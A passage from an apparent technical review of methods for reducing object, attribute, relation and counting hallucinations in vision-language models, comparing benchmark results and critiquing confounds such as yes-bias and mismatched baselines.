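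LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, is the exception. Its relation accuracy rose from 68.6% to 77.6%, and it did get better at separating true relations from false ones. The study doesn't explain why the same training had such different effects. The LLaVA-1.5 scores from before this training are identical to those in the original AMBER paper, so they may come from a run with different settings.

### Training on invented objects alone

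SENTINEL gives a cleaner test of whether work on object errors helps with other errors, because the method never checks colours, numbers or positions when building its training data. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that invented objects become more common as a caption goes on. Removing an invented object from the second sentence also makes later sentences more accurate.

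One method builds a caption one sentence at a time. The model proposes several next sentences, a program extracts the objects they mention, and two object detectors look for each object in the image. A sentence can become a preferred example if both detectors find every object in it, and it becomes a rejected example if both miss any object. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It then adds a clean sentence to the caption and repeats. About 4,000 images yielded 8,600 pairs of preferred and rejected sentences.

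The paper reports gains on six error types, but three of them (state, number and action) are parts of a fourth, attributes. These are F1 scores on AMBER:

| Model and method | Existence | Attributes | Number only | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.4% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 67.7% |
| with VCD | 81.1% | 65.6% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| with DoLa | 87.6% | 67.5% | 72.8% | 56.3% |
| with EFUF | 85.3% | 61.2% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
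| with HA-DPO | 88.2% | 66.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% |
| with SENTINEL | 88.7% | 67.6% | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 74.2% | 44.9% |
| with SENTINEL | 86.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% | 51.5% |

On this evidence, part of the benefit carries over. The smaller model gained 6.3 points on existence, 4.9 on number, 3.6 on attributes and 2.9 on relations. HA-DPO, an earlier preference method that uses pairs rewritten by GPT-4, improved the same four scores but lost about a point on state.

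However, a shift towards answering "no" could produce the same pattern. A program that always said no would score 100% on existence, about 67% on attributes and about 59% on relations. The 13-billion-parameter model scores below that on relations both before and after training. F1 alone can't show how much of SENTINEL's gain comes from better discrimination, and the LLaVA-1.5 results in the previous trial are a reason not to assume that most of it does.

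Results on HallusionBench, a separate benchmark that checks whether answers depend on the image, suggest that a large fall in invented objects is a poor guide to how well a model uses its images. SENTINEL cut the smaller model's share of captions with invented objects on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%, but raised its HallusionBench accuracy only from 46.9% to 47.6%. RLAIF-V cut the share of such captions to 7.8% but lowered HallusionBench accuracy to 35.4%.

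### Whether the captions say less

Han and colleagues' ranking could favour captions with fewer claims, because it counts denied claims without dividing by the total number of claims. They also tried ranking by the proportion of claims denied, but this reduced hallucination less.

After retraining, the models' captions mentioned only slightly fewer objects. AMBER's coverage score, the share of annotated objects that a caption mentions, fell from 51.4% to 50.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63.1% to 59.7% for LLaVA-NeXT. The retrained LLaVA-NeXT also had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum caption length than the original had at 40%, so shorter captions can't explain the whole improvement.

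An extra experiment makes the trade-off clearer. Han and colleagues required the preferred answer to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one, which removed 53% of the training pairs:

| LLaVA-1.5 | Objects covered | Captions with an invented object | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.0% | 36.4% | 74.7% |
| Trained, fewest denials preferred | 50.2% | 10.3% | 85.2% |
| Trained, with the extra rule | 57.8% | 25.9% | 80.4% |

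The last version mentions more real objects than the untrained model and invents fewer. This makes it better evidence that descriptions improved than the version Han and colleagues preferred, although theirs has the lower error rate.

Coverage counts only objects, though. A model could stop mentioning colours, numbers and positions without lowering its coverage score, and its rate of attribute and relation errors would fall. Peng and colleagues leave coverage out of their main AMBER results, but they did ask GPT-4o-mini to rate how detailed the captions were. The smaller model's average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of ten. This suggests that the captions didn't shrink, but a general rating of detail wouldn't show which kinds of detail had gone.

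Adding attributes and relations to the training signal for captions did not help either. When Han and colleagues ranked captions by denied attributes and relations as well as denied objects, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 12.5% to 15.2%, while F1 on the yes/no questions barely changed. They suspect the cause is the model's short answers, which are less reliable on attributes and relations than on objects. If the model can't judge a position when asked directly, its answers are a poor guide to which caption describes it correctly.

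### Training on verbs

Instead of hoping for gains to spread from objects, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on actions in *Verb Mirage*. They took 60,000 examples from Pangea, which combines existing collections of labelled actions under a common set of verbs, and compared the result with three models whose makers had fine-tuned them against hallucination in general:

| | Yes/no, object named | Yes/no, verb only | Multiple choice, object named | Multiple choice, verb only |
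|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| REVERIE | 40.7% | 41.9% | 37.9% | 41.3% |
| HaloQuest | 70.6% | 72.7% | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| Octopus | 52.1% | 53.5% | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Verb training | 78.5% | 77.4% | 61.7% | 60.8% |

The verb-trained model's largest gains are on yes/no questions, but much of this improvement again comes from saying yes less often. On verb-only questions, its F1 score stayed at about 62% while accuracy rose by 18 points. Those figures imply that its false acceptance rate fell from about 61% to 11%, but that the share of real actions it confirmed also fell, from about 98% to 54%.

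The gains of four and ten points on multiple choice are better evidence that the model learned something about actions, because yes-bias has no direct effect there. By comparison, HaloQuest also did much better on yes/no questions but slightly worse on multiple choice.

Verb training did not noticeably harm general ability, since accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of academic subjects, went from 32.2% to 33.0%. But some of the improvement on verbs could have come from similar labelling in the training and test collections, and the trial doesn't show whether verb training helps with positions, colours or counts.

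### Letting a detector overrule the model

An alternative is to leave the model as it is and catch its mistakes. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, trained a detector that estimates whether each object in a caption is real. One part of the detector uses signals from inside the model, such as the attention in each head and the model's confidence. Another uses only the object's place in the caption and how often the caption mentions it. The detector combines the two estimates, f and g:

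P(real) = f × g ÷ [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

Suppose a model mentions a bowl once, late in its description of the kitchen. If 60% of objects mentioned this way are real (g = 0.6) but the internal signals suggest that the bowl is not (f = 0.2), the probability that the bowl is real is 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or 27%.

For captions, GPT-5 then deletes the objects that the detector rejects. This reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 51.6% to 17.6%. The F1 score for objects, which also falls when a caption omits real ones, stayed at about 75%. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the share fell from 24.8% to 12.2%, again with no loss of F1.

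Zohrabi and colleagues adapted the detector to AMBER's attribute and relation questions by replacing the model's answers with the detector's. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 88.1% on attributes and from 67.4% to 81.2% on relations. Unlike the retrained LLaVA-1.5, the detector distinguished true statements from false ones better than the original model did. It accepted 80% of the true statements about relations, compared with 55% for the model alone, while accepting only slightly more of the false ones.

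The result bears on the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues, because if a detector that draws on a model's own signals can correct many of its answers about colours and positions, the model had grounds for doubt that its answers left out. However, a trained detector may also learn which answers tend to be right in AMBER, where templates generate the questions, so it needs a test on a different benchmark. The attribute scores before and after correction aren't quite consistent with a single set of questions, because they imply that "yes" was right 56% of the time in one case and 50% in the other.

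The detector does not change the model, which would go on giving the same wrong answers. Somebody also has to label examples of each kind of error before the detector can catch it.

### Bringing in new visual evidence

Kestrel, a method by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Kestrel*, is different because it gives the model evidence it didn't have. Asked whether there are four cups on the kitchen table, it works like this:

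1. The model gives a first answer and rewrites the question as a claim to check, such as "there are four cups".
2. SAM3, a separate program that outlines objects in images, finds the cups. Kestrel saves the outlines, boxes and enlarged crops.
3. Kestrel turns these into short written findings. The number of outlines gives the count, the centres of the boxes give relative positions, and the crops help with colour.
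4. The model judges whether the findings support the claim, contradict it or are insufficient, and has to cite them.
5. The answer changes only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Otherwise Kestrel keeps it and may look again, up to three times.

Mao and colleagues tested Kestrel on four subsets of MME, each scored out of 200:

| Model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
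| Qwen3-VL-8B | 195.0 → 200.0 | 175.0 → 186.7 | 168.3 → 180.0 | 193.3 → 193.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 200.0 → 200.0 | 175.0 → 186.7 | 175.0 → 181.7 | 193.3 → 195.0 |

The pattern makes sense, because outlines and boxes are most useful for counting and locating things. Colour scores barely changed, but both models were already close to the maximum. MME's subsets are very small, and models earn extra points for answering both questions about an image correctly, so a gain of 11.7 points represents only a few answers.

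POPE has enough questions to show which parts of the method matter. On its MSCOCO questions, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 87.37% alone and 89.45% with Kestrel. Accuracy reached only 87.44% when the model reconsidered its own answer, and 87.58% with Kestrel's full checking procedure but without SAM3, so rechecking evidently helps little without new evidence. SAM3 without the checking procedure did no better (87.50%), so the model also needs help using SAM3's output.

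This is the clearest example of a remedy for poor perception, and the evidence it cites lets a user see why an answer changed. However, it takes 18.8 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 for the model alone. Comparing box centres also suits "left of" much better than "behind", and it can't distinguish holding a cup from washing it.

### Methods built for relations

Zheng and colleagues based their method, detect-then-calibrate, on the finding that wrong answers about relations tend to come with low confidence. In their tests, LLaVA and MiniGPT4-v2 gave wrong answers an average probability between 62% and 80%, while they put the usual figure for correct answers at up to 95%. The method first measures the entropy of the possible answers, which is highest when they are equally likely:

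E = −Σ p × log p

If the entropy E is above 0.9, the method recalculates the answer by contrasting the model's last layer with the layer two before it. Otherwise it keeps the original answer. For a yes/no question, if entropy is measured in bits, the method recalculates the answer when the more likely option has a probability below about 68%.

The reasoning behind the second step is hard to follow. Zheng and colleagues argue that errors arise in the last layers, but the published formula divides the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's, so the answer whose probability rose by the largest ratio scores highest. Suppose "yes" falls from 60% to 55% between the two layers and "no" rises from 40% to 45%. "No" then scores higher (0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 1.125, against 0.55 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.92), although "yes" was more probable in both layers. The setting that should control the strength of the correction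 also cancels out of the formula as printed, so the code may differ from the published formula.

These are LLaVA-13B's error rates with detect-then-calibrate and three general decoding methods:

| Method | Reefknot | MMRel | R-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.1% | 40.4% | 29.5% |
| VCD | 38.3% | 42.0% | 22.1% |
| DoLa | 37.0% | 39.7% | 23.5% |
| OPERA | 35.7% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Detect-then-calibrate | 34.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |

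The gain on Reefknot, the authors' own benchmark, is modest, and VCD does as well on R-Bench. Only the MMRel result stands out, and it needs an independent rerun. Changing uncertain yes/no answers helps only if more than half of them were wrong, which would happen if the model leaned heavily towards one answer. The correction may therefore work mainly by countering yes-bias. The detection step alone could be more useful for honesty, because a model could use the same signal to say it isn't sure.

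Two other methods have the model state the relation before it answers. In Tri-HE, Wu and colleagues put triplets describing the image into the prompt, such as (dog, under, table), and report fewer hallucinations than in other open models. ChainMPQ breaks a question into smaller ones about the first object, the second object and the link between them, and includes each answer when asking the next. Both might help a model that would otherwise never attend to the part of the image where the dog and table meet. Neither adds evidence from outside the model, so a wrong triplet or early answer could cause errors in later steps.

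The two attention studies described earlier also led to remedies. Relation-aware visual enhancement (RVE), by Qin and colleagues, finds the heads whose attention changes most when the verb in a question changes and strengthens their attention to the image. Inertia-aware visual excitation (IVE), by Gong and colleagues, is meant to stop attention from lingering by favouring regions that are newly gaining attention over those that already had it.

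RVE's reported gains vary widely depending on who measured them. Its own paper reports that it raised LLaVA-1.5's score on AMBER's relation questions from 58.41 to 71.81. A rival group measured a gain of 0.80 points on Reefknot's yes/no questions. The two results don't contradict each other because the benchmarks differ, but the starting score of 58.41 is low. For the same unmodified model on AMBER relations, Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% and an F1 of 65.6%, Zohrabi and colleagues report 67.4% and 66.3%, and Peng and colleagues report an F1 of 67.7%. From any of those starting points, a final score of 71.81 would be a much smaller gain or none at all.

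*HaloProbe* raises a broader concern about methods that adjust attention. Averaged over whole captions, models attend more to the image when naming real objects than when naming invented ones. But attention to the image declines as a caption goes on, and invented objects tend to come later. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared objects at the same position in the caption, the invented ones often received as much image attention or more. They also found that one attention-boosting method made LLaVA-1.5's captions more repetitive, increasing the longest repeated passage from 3.2 tokens to 7.0 on average. RVE and IVE are more selective than a general boost, so they may avoid this repetition, but comparing attention in right and wrong answers is a weak basis for any of these methods unless the comparison accounts for position.

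Geo3R, which focuses on spatial reasoning, has a similar problem. The Tri-HE figures it quotes for LLaVA-1.5 don't match Tri-HE's own results, so any improvement over the quoted figures needs to be checked against a fresh run.

### Gains on all four kinds of error

In these trials, only SENTINEL and HA-DPO raised the same model's scores on objects, attributes, relations and number, though Kestrel did the same with Qwen3-VL except that colour stayed level. The gains from SENTINEL and HA-DPO, which are both training methods, may partly reflect models becoming more likely to answer "no", and Kestrel's gains are based on very few questions.

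Counting is the least tested of the four. AMBER and MME only test whether the model can correctly confirm or reject a number. Han and colleagues give an example in which both the original LLaVA-1.5 and the retrained version described five oysters in a photograph only as "several", which is true but doesn't give the number.

In a more worrying example of theirs, a parking meter charged $4 per hour. Asked for the price, the original model answered $4.20, while the retrained one answered $7.23 and added that the meter's instructions displayed this price. Preference pairs of this kind reward answers that pass the model's own questioning. Unlike support-completion training, they include no examples of declining to answer when the image is missing or wrong. A model trained on them can invent fewer objects and still claim to have read a price that isn't there.
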